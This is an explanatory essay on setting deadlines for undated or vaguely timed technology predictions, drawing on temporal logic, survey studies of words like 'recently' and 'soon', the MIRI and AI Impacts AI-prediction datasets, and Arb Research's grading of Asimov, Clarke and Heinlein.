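# Assigning deadlines to undated and open-ended technology predictions

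## Why a prediction needs a deadline

Researchers and funders review old technology predictions to learn how often forecasters were right, and so how far to trust current forecasts. They can't tell whether a prediction was right unless it clearly specifies both an event that an observer could recognise and a window of time in which the event should occur.

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, reviewed the record of forecasts looking ten or more years ahead and found many too imprecise to judge. Its examples all have dates but describe the event vaguely. One, from 1964, predicted a central data storage facility with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, but "wide access" could mean thousands of users or billions. A forecast is equally hard to judge if it describes the event clearly but gives no date, or only a word such as "soon". Anyone grading such a forecast has to decide how to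 handle the missing date.

An undated claim is a prediction that names an event but gives no calendar date or number of years. It may contain a time word, meaning a word or phrase such as "soon", "eventually" or "within a generation" that places the event in time without dating it. The deadline is the date after which a prediction counts as wrong if the event has not happened, and the horizon is the time from the prediction to the deadline. The evaluation date is the day a grader checks what has happened and judges the prediction. A forecast made at the end of 1970 for the end of 1990 has a horizon of twenty years, whether someone grades it in 1991 or in 2026.

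### One claim with seven endings

Suppose that on the last day of 1970 a computer scientist declares that machines will translate novels as well as people do, and everyone accepts the same test. For example, machines pass if a panel of bilingual readers cannot tell which translation a person made. People can then disagree only about the timing. The table lists six ways to end the claim, along with the flat denial that machines will ever do it.

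| Ending | What would show it right | What would show it wrong | When a grader can give the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| by 1990 | The event happens on or before 31 December 1990 | That day passes without the event | On the day of the event, or at the deadline |
| soon | The event happens so early that every reader would call it soon | So many years pass that no reader would still call it soon | Right: within the first few years. Wrong: after some decades. In between, readers disagree |
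| within a generation | The event happens before the shortest plausible generation runs out | The longest plausible generation runs out without the event | As for "soon", with a narrower band of disagreement |
| in our lifetime | The event happens while the people meant by "our" are alive | The last of them dies without seeing it | On the day of the event, or at a death whose date nobody knew in 1970 |
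| not for fifty years | The end of 2020 arrives without the event | The event happens on any earlier day | Wrong: on the day of the event. Right: at the end of 2020 |
| eventually | The event happens, on any date | Nothing that an observer could see by any given date | Right: on the day of the event. Wrong: at no time |
| never | Nothing that an observer could see by any given date | The event happens, on any date | Wrong: on the day of the event. Right: at no time |

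Two of the endings, "by 1990" and "not for fifty years", give the grader a fixed date by which the prediction must prove right or wrong. If the event hasn't happened by that date, a "by 1990" prediction is wrong and a "not for fifty years" prediction is right, because the first sets a latest date for the event and the second sets an earliest date.

Predictions that say "soon" or "within a generation" can sometimes be graded. Open Philanthropy allows that a grader can judge a vague forecast when every reasonable reading of it leads to the same verdict, and the same reasoning works for vague times. If machines had passed the test in 1972, everyone would have agreed that "soon" was right. If they had not passed it by 2020, hardly anyone would defend the word. But if they had passed it between those dates, in 1988 for example, some readers would say it was soon enough and others would say it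 was too late.

"In our lifetime" has a different weakness, because the speaker has not specified whose lifetime counts. A death has an exact date, so the deadline would be exact if the grader knew whose death set it. If "our" refers to the speaker, who was forty in 1970, the window probably closes early in the 21st century, but it could stay open past 2050 if "our" includes the children in the audience.

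### "Eventually" and "never"

If a technology arrives, the prediction that it would "eventually" arrive is right and the prediction that it would "never" arrive is wrong. But no finite wait can settle either prediction, because the technology could still arrive later. A grader who has waited fifty years and seen nothing therefore can't mark either one right or wrong.

Fifty years without success are evidence against an open-ended prediction, but they don't settle it. Take someone who in 1970 gave an 80% chance that machines would ever pass the test, made up of 40% for the next fifty years and 40% for all the time after. Once the fifty years have passed without success, the chance of "eventually" falls to 40 out of the remaining 60, or about 67%, and the chance of "never" rises from 20% to about 33%. More waiting won't settle the prediction either, as long as some probability remains on later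 dates.

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, built much of his theory on this asymmetry. A purely existential statement says that something exists without giving a place or time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* uses the example "Unicorns exist", which can't be refuted by failing to find a unicorn in one place because there could be one somewhere else. One black swan refutes "All swans are white", but no number of white swans proves it. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper supposed that some sequence of Latin couplets, spoken in the right way at the right time and place, makes the Devil appear. He thought this statement was false, but wrote that "No observation in the world can establish its falsity" (passage reproduced in a forum thread, Pelle's *Karl Popper*, 2019).

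An "eventually" claim has the same form, with dates in place of unicorns. Write E(t) for "the event happens at time t". Then "eventually" is ∃t E(t), meaning the event happens at some t, and "never" is ∀t ¬E(t), meaning it fails to happen at every t. Each is the negation of the other, so whatever confirms one refutes the other. Popper's "basic statements" come close to solving this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes them as taking the form "There is an X at Y", for instance that a perpetual motion machine stands in a particular region of space and time. An observer can search that region. A deadline sets a region of time to search in the same way. "By 1990" is ∃t ≤ 1990 E(t), where t ranges over dates from the making of the claim to the end of 1990, and a grader can check that whole period.

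Computer scientists who prove programs correct have defined the same two kinds of claim exactly. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property P as a set of such sequences. Let α stand for any finite history, β for any infinite continuation, and αβ for α followed by β. P is a liveness property if every finite history has some continuation that makes P true: ∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ P. P is a safety property if every sequence σ outside P has a finite opening σᵢ, its first i states, after which no continuation can make P true: ∀σ ∉ P ∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P. If each state describes the world in one year, "eventually" is a liveness property and "never" is a safety property.

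A finite history can confirm an "eventually" claim but never refute it. Liveness covers only the impossibility of refutation. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) uses the term "guarantee", or "co-safety", for properties that a finite history can confirm. A liveness property need not be a co-safety property. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) gives the example of a claim that something happens again and again without end, which no finite history can confirm or refute. A forecaster who says that AI research will always go through another "winter", a collapse of funding and interest, makes a claim of this kind, and even ten winters would not settle it.

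In the same literature, the counterpart to a grader is a monitor, a program that watches another program run and reports whether a property holds. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) explains that a monitor for a safety property can report only "violated" or "inconclusive", and a monitor for a co-safety property only "satisfied" or "inconclusive". A grader's equivalent of "inconclusive" is "unresolved", which means that the claim can't be called right or wrong at the evaluation date. The paper adds that someone with a model of how the system behaves may be able to settle what observation alone leaves open. Similarly, a proof that a predicted machine is physically impossible would refute an "eventually" forecast without any waiting, but technology forecasts seldom come with such a proof.

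Adding a deadline to a prediction changes its logical type. Henzinger (1992) observes in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* that the promise of a good thing "eventually" is a classical liveness property, while the promise of it within a certain amount of time has many characteristics of safety, because time will reach the limit. Henzinger uses "soon" for the bounded promise, with the amount of time stated. Forecasters usually say "soon" without stating an amount, so the grader has to find it elsewhere.

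A grader has to split some claims into parts before grading them. Many people who say "not for fifty years" also mean that the event will happen at some point after that. Their full claim combines a safety property (no success before the end of 2020) with a liveness property (success at some later time). Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so in principle any such claim can be split this way. The grader can rule on the safety part by the end of 2020. If the machines have not succeeded by then, the speaker was right about the fifty years, and the liveness part stays open.

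### The MIRI dataset

Predictions about AI are a good source of real cases because researchers have collected several decades of them in one place. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a database of 257 predictions made since 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter assembled it for the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), by searching the literature. In *AI timeline prediction data*, which released the data, Armstrong credits Kaj Sotala with analysing and categorising the entries, and Luke Muehlhauser and the institute with commissioning and paying for the work. The entries include Armstrong's own 2007 forecast that AI would arrive in 2207, which he no longer stood by.

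Armstrong and Sotala sort predictions about AI into four types. Timelines and outcome predictions are claims about when AI will reach some milestone. Scenarios are conditional claims, such as that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were easy to copy and cheap to run. Plans are proposed ways to build AI, such as scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer. Issues and metastatements include arguments about the whole field, such as the argument that AI is impossible.

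Of the 257 statements, 95 could be read as giving a date for human-level AI. The other 162 could not, but not all of them are undated claims, because a conditional scenario or an argument about the nature of mind may predict no event at all. Some come close to saying "never", and a speaker who holds that AI is impossible gives no date to plot. Some of the 95 did not name a specific year either. Armstrong reduced each of them to a single year, and he reports having to decide whether phrases such as "within thirty years" and "during this century" meant a range or an end date. Once each of the 95 had a year, he and Sotala could count failures, and in 2012 they found fifteen.

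The collection has known faults. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts predict alike, almost certainly rested on a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the predictor was an expert. That error does not affect the dates. Repeated entries are a bigger problem for counting verdicts. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec, Rodney Brooks and others appear more than once, so one person's optimism can count as several failures or several successes.

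AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes an edited version that deals with part of this. Its editors removed duplicates, survey summaries, entries that did not seem to concern general AI, and predictions that the same person had made less than ten years apart. They also added some missing predictions, which brought the total to 65 at their last count. The median of the years Armstrong had assigned stayed at 2030, while the mean moved from 2040 to 2046, so the typical date does not depend much on which version a grader uses. Both versions consist mainly of statements that people chose to make in public, and AI Impacts found that surveys of similar groups gave dates roughly a decade later.

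### What a grader can do

A grader who wants a verdict on an undated claim can supply an imputed deadline, one that the speaker never gave, or can find a way to manage without a single date. The stated procedure for doing either is a grading rule. The main options are these:

- The grader can turn the time word into a number of years and apply that number to every speaker who uses the word.
- The grader can borrow a horizon from the context, for instance from a dated forecast in the same article.
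- The grader can take the end of the speaker's expected lifetime as the deadline.
- The grader can leave the claim open and record it as unresolved for as long as the event has not happened.
- The grader can test the claim against a range of possible deadlines, give each a weight, and report a verdict spread over all of them.

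## Turning time words into years

To turn a time word into years, a grader needs a start date and a length of time. The start date is usually easy to find because most predictions have a publication date. The length is easy to find only if the speaker gave a number. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Semantic Parsing Framework for End-to-End Time Normalization*, train language models to convert time expressions into calendar dates, so that "three days ago" in a text of 25 August 2024 becomes 22 August. Their code for "recent years", in a text from February 1998, records the date of the text and the unit (years) but leaves the number of years blank. To set a deadline for "soon", a grader has to supply the missing number.

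### How long ago is "recently"?

The most detailed measurements concern words about the past. Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues (2025), in *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials*, used a survey of adult native English speakers that tested "just", "recently", "some time ago" and "long time ago". The survey paired each expression with six events (brushing teeth, a birthday, a vacation, a sabbatical, a year abroad and a marriage), each at seven distances in the past. In a typical item, participants read that Tom's birthday was one day ago and rated how well the sentence "Tom had his birthday recently" fitted. Each event had its own questionnaire with 100 participants, which gave 16,800 ratings in all. The researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

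Their model works in two steps. The first turns the time since the event, t, into a number x that depends on the kind of event:

x = ½ [1 + erf(t / (σₑ√2))]

Here erf is the error function from statistics, and σₑ is a spread that the researchers fitted separately for each event. At t = 0 the value of x is 0.5, and it climbs towards 1 as the event recedes. The second step compares x with a typical value μₐ for the word, with a tolerance σₐ:

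fit of the word = exp(−½ ((x − μₐ)/σₐ)²)

For a vacation that ended a month ago, x is about 0.544, because the fitted spread for a vacation is 396,579 minutes and a month is 43,800 minutes. "Recently" has μₐ = 0.45 and a tolerance of σₐ = 0.09, which gives a fit of 0.58. "Just" has μₐ = 0.48 and a much smaller tolerance of σₐ = 0.04, so its fit is only 0.28.

Each word has the same μₐ and σₐ for every event. The formula always divides time by σₑ, so changing the event stretches or shrinks the time span of every word by the same factor. The next table shows when a word's fit crosses 0.5, the middle of the rating scale, calculated from the fitted values.

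| Event | "Just" stops fitting after | "Recently" stops fitting after | "Long time ago" starts fitting after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brushing teeth | 1 hour | 2 hours | 10 hours |
| Birthday | 15 days | 31 days | 4 months |
| Vacation | 19 days | 39 days | 6 months |
| Sabbatical | 38 days | 78 days | 11 months |
| Year abroad | 59 days | 4 months | 17 months |
| Marriage | 4 months | 7 to 8 months | 2.7 years |

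"Recently" covers a period about 2,500 times as long for a marriage as for brushing teeth. A grader who gives a time word the same length for every subject, from phone updates to fusion power, therefore ignores what may be the largest influence on the word's meaning.

The model's predictions differ from the individual ratings by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Any model would have some error, because participants who saw the same sentence gave different ratings. For comparison, the researchers fitted a separate curve to each of the 24 pairs of word and event. These curves also had an average error of 0.20, though the model uses only ten fitted functions. The worst fit was for "some time ago", with an error of 0.28.

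### Where "soon" ends

"Soon" has no exact cutoff. If ten years from now is soon, then ten years and a day surely is too, and by repeating that step anyone can argue that a thousand years is soon. Kenneweg and colleagues review the main solutions philosophers have proposed, each of which suggests a different way to grade predictions.

Timothy Williamson holds that a vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody knows. A grader who agrees can assign probabilities to where the boundary of "soon" lies and spread the verdict over several deadlines. Under Kit Fine's theory, supervaluationism, a statement is true only if it is true under every acceptable way of drawing the boundary, which matches Open Philanthropy's rule for vague forecasts. In Lotfi Zadeh's fuzzy set theory, a word can apply to a degree, so if a machine arrives after twelve years, a prediction of "soon" might be 0.6 right. Kenneweg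 and colleagues adopt Williamson's view, but the survey doesn't support any one theory over the others, because it records how well people think a word fits, and those answers are consistent with all three.

### From "recently" to "soon"

All four expressions in the survey refer to the past, so applying the results to "soon" assumes that people measure future time the same way they measure past time.

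*Implicit Quantification of Temporal Adverbials* (Van Jaarsveld and Schreuder, 1985) gives the inference some support. It treats "soon" as a vague word of the same kind as "recent" and "just". In two experiments, people estimated the interval that such words convey, and they gave longer intervals when the act in the sentence usually happens rarely or takes a long time. If "soon" behaves the same way, it should convey a long interval when it refers to the invention of a new kind of machine, which is both rare and slow.

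The symmetry may not hold, however. Someone who says "recently" normally knows when the event happened and chooses a word to fit, whereas someone who says that a technology is coming "soon" doesn't know the date and may be trying to raise money or calm an audience. The choice of "soon" therefore depends on the speaker's guess about the date as well as on how they use the word, and the survey measured only usage.

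Technology forecasts also lack the information that the model needs. The 1985 experiments used everyday human acts, and the longest-range event in the later survey was a marriage, with a fitted spread of about 4.4 years. Nobody has fitted a spread for "machines translate novels as well as people do", and a first occurrence has no usual frequency to reason from. If a grader treats "soon" as the mirror image of "recently" and wants it to last ten years, the spread must be about 71 years, sixteen times that of a marriage. Nothing in the survey supports 71 over 30 or 150, so the grader has simply chosen the ten years and calculated the spread from that choice.

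The model can still help a grader be consistent. For any event, "long time ago" starts to apply at about 4.3 times the elapsed time at which "recently" stops applying. If this ratio also holds for the future, a grader who takes "soon" to mean within ten years shouldn't take "not for a long time" to start before about year 43.

### Learning lengths from dated messages

Another way to measure time words is to check how long before events with known dates people used each word in messages about them. Hürriyetoğlu (2019), in *Extracting actionable information from microtexts*, did this with Dutch tweets about 60 football matches. For each time expression, the program calculated the mean or median number of hours between tweet and kick-off across 59 matches, then used that figure to predict when the remaining match would start.

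The median tweet containing "tonight" was posted 4.8 hours before kick-off, compared with 18.5 hours for "tomorrow" and 67.9 hours for "Sunday". For tweets from the eight days before a match, estimates of the kick-off time based only on the learned medians were off by an average of 10.6 hours. Adding hand-written rules for clock times, weekdays and similar expressions cut the error to 8.0 hours. A program that gave every tweet the same typical value was off by about 20 hours.

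The means were less reliable than the medians. For "less than 1 hour", the median was 0.88 hours, as the phrase implies, but the mean was 21.4 hours because some of the tweets came long before the match. A grader who asked fifty people how long "soon" is and averaged their answers would have the same problem, since one answer of five hundred years would add ten years to the mean but hardly change the median.

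A later experiment in the same thesis added 32 concerts and tested whether lengths learned from one kind of event apply to another. Estimates of a concert's start time were off by 13.8 hours on average when the values for time expressions were learned from other concerts, and by 19.6 hours when they were learned from football. The hand-written rules did about equally well in both trials, with errors of 9.6 and 9.7 hours, because "in two hours" means the same before a concert as before a match. This agrees with the survey's finding that expressions containing a number can be reused across subjects, while vaguer ones need new measurements. The Dutch word "straks" ("soon" or "later on") was among the most frequent expressions in the football tweets, but any length learned for it there could not exceed eight days, because the study used no tweets from earlier than eight days before a match.

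The median wait between "soon" and a technology's arrival in old forecasts would not reliably show what forecasters meant by the word. Football fans know the kick-off time when they write, so the gap between tweet and match shows what they meant. Technology forecasters don't know the date, so the gap would mix the meaning of "soon" with their errors. If people said "soon" in 1960 about something that arrived in 2000, the forty years may show only that they were wrong, yet a grader who used forty years as the length of "soon" would mark them right. The sample would also leave out every technology that has still not arrived, and those have the longest waits.

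A grader cannot simply ask a language model to turn a vague time word into a year. *TRAVELER* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 3,300 questions about invented household events, and all of them did worst on the questions with vague time words. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better. But the test used the same four vague words, all about the past, and the researchers had to survey people to get an answer key. No such key exists for "soon" in a technology forecast.

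So the grader has to choose how many years "soon" means, and these studies are mainly useful for making that choice. The number should depend on the subject. The grader should set it before checking which predictions came true, apply it to every speaker on that subject, and publish it with the verdicts. For the 1970 claim about translating novels, allowing five, ten or twenty years gives a deadline at the end of 1975, 1980 or 1990. If the machines had passed the test in 1988, the speaker would have been right only if "soon" meant twenty years.

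### "Within a generation" and "a few thousand days"

Some phrases contain a unit of time but don't specify how long the unit is or how many units are meant. These are easier to convert into years than "soon", because the grader can list the plausible values and check how each one affects the result.

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky used the phrase "within a generation" in a 1960s forecast, but a generation has no fixed length. In the family sense, it is the time between a person's birth and the birth of their children. People commonly put it at 20, 25 or 30 years, or at 33 by the old rule of three generations to a century. The figure depends on whether one counts from the mother or the father, and from the first child or all of them. It also varies by country and period, so a grader who wants a measured value has to choose both. "Generation" can also mean a group of people born in the same years,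 such as the baby boomers, or everyone now alive. In the last sense, the phrase means roughly "in our lifetime", which needs a different method.

In September 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was possible in "a few thousand days", though he said it might take longer. The phrase gives a unit but no exact number. Strictly, a statement that something is possible by a date isn't wrong if it hasn't happened by then, so a grader who sets a deadline should state that they are treating the sentence as a forecast.

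| Phrase | Reading | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| "Within a generation", said at the end of 1970 | 20 years | End of 1990 |
| | 25 years | End of 1995 |
| | 30 years | End of 2000 |
| | 33 years | End of 2003 |
| "A few thousand days", written in late September 2024 | 2,000 days (5.5 years) | March 2030 |
| | 3,000 days (8.2 years) | December 2032 |
| | 5,000 days (13.7 years) | June 2038 |

The table's readings of Altman's phrase lie more than eight years apart, even though the phrase is in days. That gap is nearly as wide as the ten years between reading "soon" as five years and reading it as fifteen. The lowest reading is probably too strict, because English speakers can say "a couple of thousand" for 2,000, and 3,000 is a more natural minimum for "a few". By early October 2026, about 740 days had passed, so the deadline had not arrived under any of the readings.

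"Within" helps a grader because it marks an outer limit. Someone who says "within a generation" would be right if the event came the next year. "In a few thousand days" is less clear, because it could mean an outer limit or a rough arrival date. If it means a rough date, an arrival after only 400 days would also count against the forecast.

### Reducing every statement to one date

The same doubt about limits and best guesses runs through the MIRI dataset. Armstrong and Sotala wanted to plot the 95 dated predictions on one graph, and Armstrong used these rules to give each a single year:

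- If the speaker gave a range, he took the midpoint and rounded it down.
- If the speaker gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- If the entry collected the opinions of several experts, he took the date of the median expert.
- If the speaker gave a date only for a partial AI or for a superintelligent one, he took that date without adjusting it. The list held about as many of one as of the other, and not many of either.
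- If the wording left open whether the speaker meant a range or an end date, he read extracts from the source and made a judgement call.

The last rule can move a date further than all the others combined. "Within thirty years" in a text from 1970 gives 2000 if read as an end date, but 1985 if read as a range starting in 1970 and dated by its midpoint. "During this century", written in 2005, gives either 2100 or 2052. Armstrong and Sotala encouraged readers to produce their own estimates, and several readers' dates for one statement can serve as a distribution of possible deadlines.

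Midpoints work better for placing predictions on the graph than for judging whether they failed, because a midpoint estimates the speaker's best guess, not a deadline. Suppose a forecaster judges the chances perfectly and names the year by which an event has a 50% chance of having happened. In about half of such forecasts, the year will pass without the event, so a grader who counts these as failures will find a failure rate of about 50% in flawless forecasts. The midpoint is even harsher on someone who said "within thirty years", because it sets the deadline at fifteen years.

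A grader can avoid this by keeping two dates for each statement. One is the best guess at the date the forecaster meant, which is useful for measuring how many years early or late the forecaster was. The other is the last date the words allow, which serves as the deadline.

### Two bounds in place of one date

AI Impacts replaced the single date with two bounds, which it derived from what each statement implies about the chance that human-level AI exists by a given year.

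- The minimum probable year (minPY) is the earliest year at which the statement implies that AI is more likely than not.
- The maximum improbable year (maxIY) is the latest year at which the statement implies that AI is less likely than not.

Let p(y) be the speaker's probability that human-level AI exists by year y. A statement that implies p(y) > ½ gives a minPY, and one that implies p(y) < ½ gives a maxIY. If m is the year in which p(y) reaches ½, then maxIY ≤ m ≤ minPY. The "minimum" year is the later bound because it is the minimum only among the years that the speaker has called probable.

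Many statements give only one of the two bounds. If someone disagrees that human-level AI will exist in 2050, their statement gets a maxIY of 2050 and no minPY, though they may also think AI improbable in 2065. The next table lists three statements from AI Impacts, plus a range and a "within" claim, and applies both sets of rules to each as if the speaker had made it in 2010.

| Statement | Armstrong's single date | maxIY | minPY |
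|---|---|---|---|
| AI will arrive in about 2045 | 2045 | 2045 | 2045 |
| AI will arrive between 2030 and 2060 | 2045 | 2030 | 2060 |
| AI will arrive within thirty years | 2025 as a range, 2040 as an end date | None | 2040 |
| AI will not be here by 2080 | No rule covers it | 2080 | None |
| AI will obviously exist before 3000 AD | 2505 as a range, 3000 as an end date | None | 3000 |

The pair of bounds is most useful for the last two rows. "Not by 2080" sets an earliest date and "before 3000 AD" sets a latest one, and a single column of expected years hides that difference. AI Impacts points out another weakness in Armstrong's rules, which can place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, although the two speakers probably meant much the same thing.

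The bounds can also mislead. The speaker who was sure of AI before 3000 AD may have expected it by 2050, but a minPY of 3000 doesn't show that. AI Impacts explains that the recorded year depends on what the speaker was asked. Someone who thinks AI is more likely than not by 2020, and who answers yes to a question about 2060, gets a minPY of 2060. Such dates therefore tend to be later than people's real expectations.

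AI Impacts then compared the results across the dataset. The first column below uses the original 95 predictions, and the other three use AI Impacts' edited version.

| | Original single dates (Armstrong and Sotala) | Single dates after editing | minPY | maxIY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2040 | 2046 | 2067 | 2067 |
| Median | 2030 | 2030 | 2037 | 2033 |

The medians differ by at most seven years and the means by 27. AI Impacts calls its own means "fairly meaningless" because a few extreme dates, like the one in 3000 AD, dominate them. The medians for minPY and maxIY also come from partly different sets of statements, since a speaker who gave only one bound appears in only one column. The choice of reading therefore matters fairly little for estimating when people typically expect AI. But a grader has to judge single statements, and the choice can move the date of one by decades or, in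 the last row of the earlier table, by almost five centuries.

When a statement sets a limit, such as "within thirty years" or "not by 2080", a grader can use its minPY as a deadline and its maxIY as an earliest date. This doesn't work for "in about 2045". Both bounds are 2045, so an arrival in 2044 would count as too early and one in 2046 as too late. "About" plainly allows some years on either side, and the grader has to decide how many.

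### Reading a bare year

Even an ordinary date needs some interpretation. In the scheme Su and colleagues use, "1990" means the interval from the start of 1 January 1990 up to, but not including, the start of 1991. A forecast of "2030" likewise covers all 365 days of that year.

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) graphs how two members of that forecasting group changed their minds about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly what people can. The graph needed a single point for each forecast, so the group placed a bare year at its midpoint, and 2030 became 2030.5. The group says it did this because it has no record of which part of the year the forecaster meant. It followed more exact wording where it could, so "EOY 2029", meaning the end of that year, became 2030.0, and December 2030 became 2030.95.

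The same post makes much bolder conversions. In 2018 one of the two forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, put a 30% chance on machines matching human intelligence by 2040, which the post converts to a median of "maybe something like 2070". By early 2020 he had moved to 40% by 2040, and the post gives a median of about 2050. A rise of ten percentage points brings the estimated median forward by about twenty years, and the size of that shift depends entirely on the shape the converter assumes for the rest of the probability curve. AI Impacts' definitions would yield less information from the same statements but would require no such assumption. Both 30% and 40% are below one half, so each gives a maxIY of 2040 and no minPY.

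The deadline for a prediction that AGI will arrive "in 2030" should be the last day of that year. If AGI arrives that October, the forecast is right, but a midyear deadline of 2030.5 would make it three months late. "By 2030" is ambiguous, since some people mean before the year begins and others mean before it ends. A grader who uses the later date gives the forecaster the benefit of the doubt.

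## Borrowing a horizon from the context

Many predictions contain no time word, or only one, such as "one day", that suggests no particular length of time. A grader has to look outside the sentence to set a deadline for these claims. The sources, from closest to most remote, are a date elsewhere in the same text, the occasion for which the speaker made the claim, the speaker's other predictions, other people's predictions of similar events, and a default window for all undated claims.

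Suppose the computer scientist of 1970 had written only "Machines will translate novels as well as people do." The table shows invented evidence a grader might find and the deadline that would follow from it.

| Where the grader looks | What the grader finds | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The rest of the article | Every other forecast in it is for 1985 | End of 1985 |
| The occasion | A magazine commissioned the article for an issue on life in 2000 | End of 2000 |
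| The speaker's other predictions | They typically look 20 years ahead | End of 1990 |
| Other people's predictions | Colleagues typically expect such machines in 25 years | End of 1995 |
| A default window | The grader allows 10 years for every undated claim | End of 1980 |

If the machines had passed the test in 1988, the claim would be right under three of these deadlines and wrong under the other two. A closer source is usually more reliable because it contains more information about the claim, though even the closest source can be misleading.

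### A date elsewhere in the text

Some predictions have a deadline that depends on another date. In 1949 the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke wrote that robot explorers would be all over Mars "Before this story is twice its present age". Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, lists this as a wrong prediction about 1983. That deadline is correct only if the story was 34 years old in 1949, so a grader has to find out when the story began.

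A date that appears near a prediction in the text may belong to a different claim. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov predicted permanent cities in space in a 1990 book that mostly describes the years up to 2000. Arb Research, a consultancy that graded his predictions, at first gave the claim a deadline of 2000. After a reader asked about it, Arb found that the passage mentioned no date nearer than the year 3000 and moved the claim to its list of unresolved predictions.

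A date in the claim's own sentence should normally take priority over a date from anywhere else. Karnofsky doesn't follow this rule for two of Clarke's predictions. In 1960 Clarke imagined factories extracting metals from the sea "perhaps before the end of this century", but Karnofsky lists this as a prediction about 2010. In 1964 Clarke wrote that people might do business from Tahiti as easily as from London "perhaps only fifty years from now", which gives 2014, but Karnofsky lists it under 2000. Using Clarke's dates would give the same verdicts, because nobody had built the factories by 2000 or 2010, and the Tahiti prediction had already come true by 2000.

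### The occasion

If a text gives no date for a claim, the reason it was written may imply one. In 1964 Asimov described a World's Fair of 2014, so all the predictions in the piece are for 2014. A prediction dated this way describes the world in that year. Asimov wrote that people would use their phone screens to study documents, which is correct if such phones existed in 2014, no matter when they first appeared. He also wrote that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, which would have been wrong if a crew had landed there in 2010. Karnofsky counts both predictions as correct.

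A book's title can set the date in the same way. Clarke's *July 20, 2019: Life in the 21st Century* (1986) takes its date from the fiftieth anniversary of the first Moon landing. Arb's spreadsheet of Clarke's predictions gives 2019 as the target year for many claims from this book, including some whose wording suggests a much earlier date. Clarke called 8mm video the home-movie medium of the "near future", and he said people with special interests would "soon" publish their own magazines from desktop computers. The spreadsheet gives both claims a horizon of 33 years, which is longer than many readers would allow for "soon", and the extra time can only raise the chance that a claim that something will happen is judged correct.

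A deadline taken from the year in a title can also fall before the predicted technology arrives. Clarke wrote that engineers were working on computers that program computers, and that thousands of programmers would have to retrain as these machines came on the market. The passage gives no date, so Arb used the title year, 2019, and marked the claim wrong. Language models that write software came on the market after 2019, so a grader with a later deadline would have to reexamine what happened to programmers.

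Arb did not always take the deadline from the book's title. The spreadsheet gives 2000 for a claim about home medical tests "By the year 2000", as the sentence requires. But it gives 2019 for an "antideath hormone therapy" that a character in the book begins in 2002. Nobody has such a therapy, so the extra years did not affect the score. If the therapy had arrived in 2010, they would have turned a miss into a hit.

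A grader can also take the deadline from an interviewer's question. As with AI Impacts' bounds, the year then comes from the person who asked, and using it may be generous to the speaker.

### The speaker's other predictions

When neither the text nor the occasion suggests a deadline, a grader can look at how far ahead the same person usually predicted. Arb used this method in 2022, when Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, asked it to grade Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. Karnofsky wanted people who had thought about future technology but hadn't become famous for being right about it.

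Karnofsky reports that the Arb team collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, covering about a third of the three authors' nonfiction and leaving out their fiction. The team searched the files by pattern-matching and by hand, dropped predictions unrelated to technology, and worked with contractors to score the hundreds that remained. The work took about eight weeks, and Arb offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet cell it changed because of their criticism.

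The scorers judged each prediction correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known at the time) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go by). They also noted whether it concerned technology alone or technology's effects on the economy or culture. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally assigned them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions.

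Arb applied the rule to Clarke's *Profiles of the Future*, which its spreadsheet dates to 1960. Clarke wrote that "The time will certainly come" when surgeons operate on patients a world away. He also wrote that "we may one day have machines" that build solid objects from the atoms upwards, and that a brain connected by wire or radio to suitable organs could take part in any experience. None of these claims has a target year, so Arb assigned all three to 1997, 37 years after 1960. It marked the claim about machines correct, as an early description of 3D printing, and the other two incorrect.

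The rule draws on the speaker's own habits and treats all of that speaker's undated claims the same way, so a grader can't pick a convenient deadline for each one. It also keeps the undated claims in the sample. Leaving them out would have removed most of Arb's data and left only the claims with a stated year, which their authors may have been surer of than the rest.

Arb also kept the target year and the imputed year in separate columns, so readers can see which deadlines it supplied, though the separation is not perfect. Another passage in *Profiles of the Future* says that air transport may "one day" carry even the bulkiest freight. The target year for this claim is listed as 2020, as if Clarke had named it, but the quoted passage contains no year and nothing in the row explains where 2020 came from. A third column could have listed the source of each date.

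### What the Arb counts can show

Karnofsky published separate counts for several groups of predictions. One group contains the predictions scored 4 or 5 for difficulty, whether or not Arb imputed their dates. Another contains only difficult predictions that were about technology itself and had a definite date. The percentages leave out ambiguous cases.

| Author | Difficult predictions | Difficult technology predictions with a definite date |
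|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 10 correct, 11 incorrect (48%) | 5 correct, 1 incorrect (83%) |
| Clarke | 14 correct, 10 incorrect (58%) | 6 correct, 5 incorrect (55%) |
| Heinlein | 1 correct, 16 incorrect (6%) | 0 correct, 1 incorrect (0%) |

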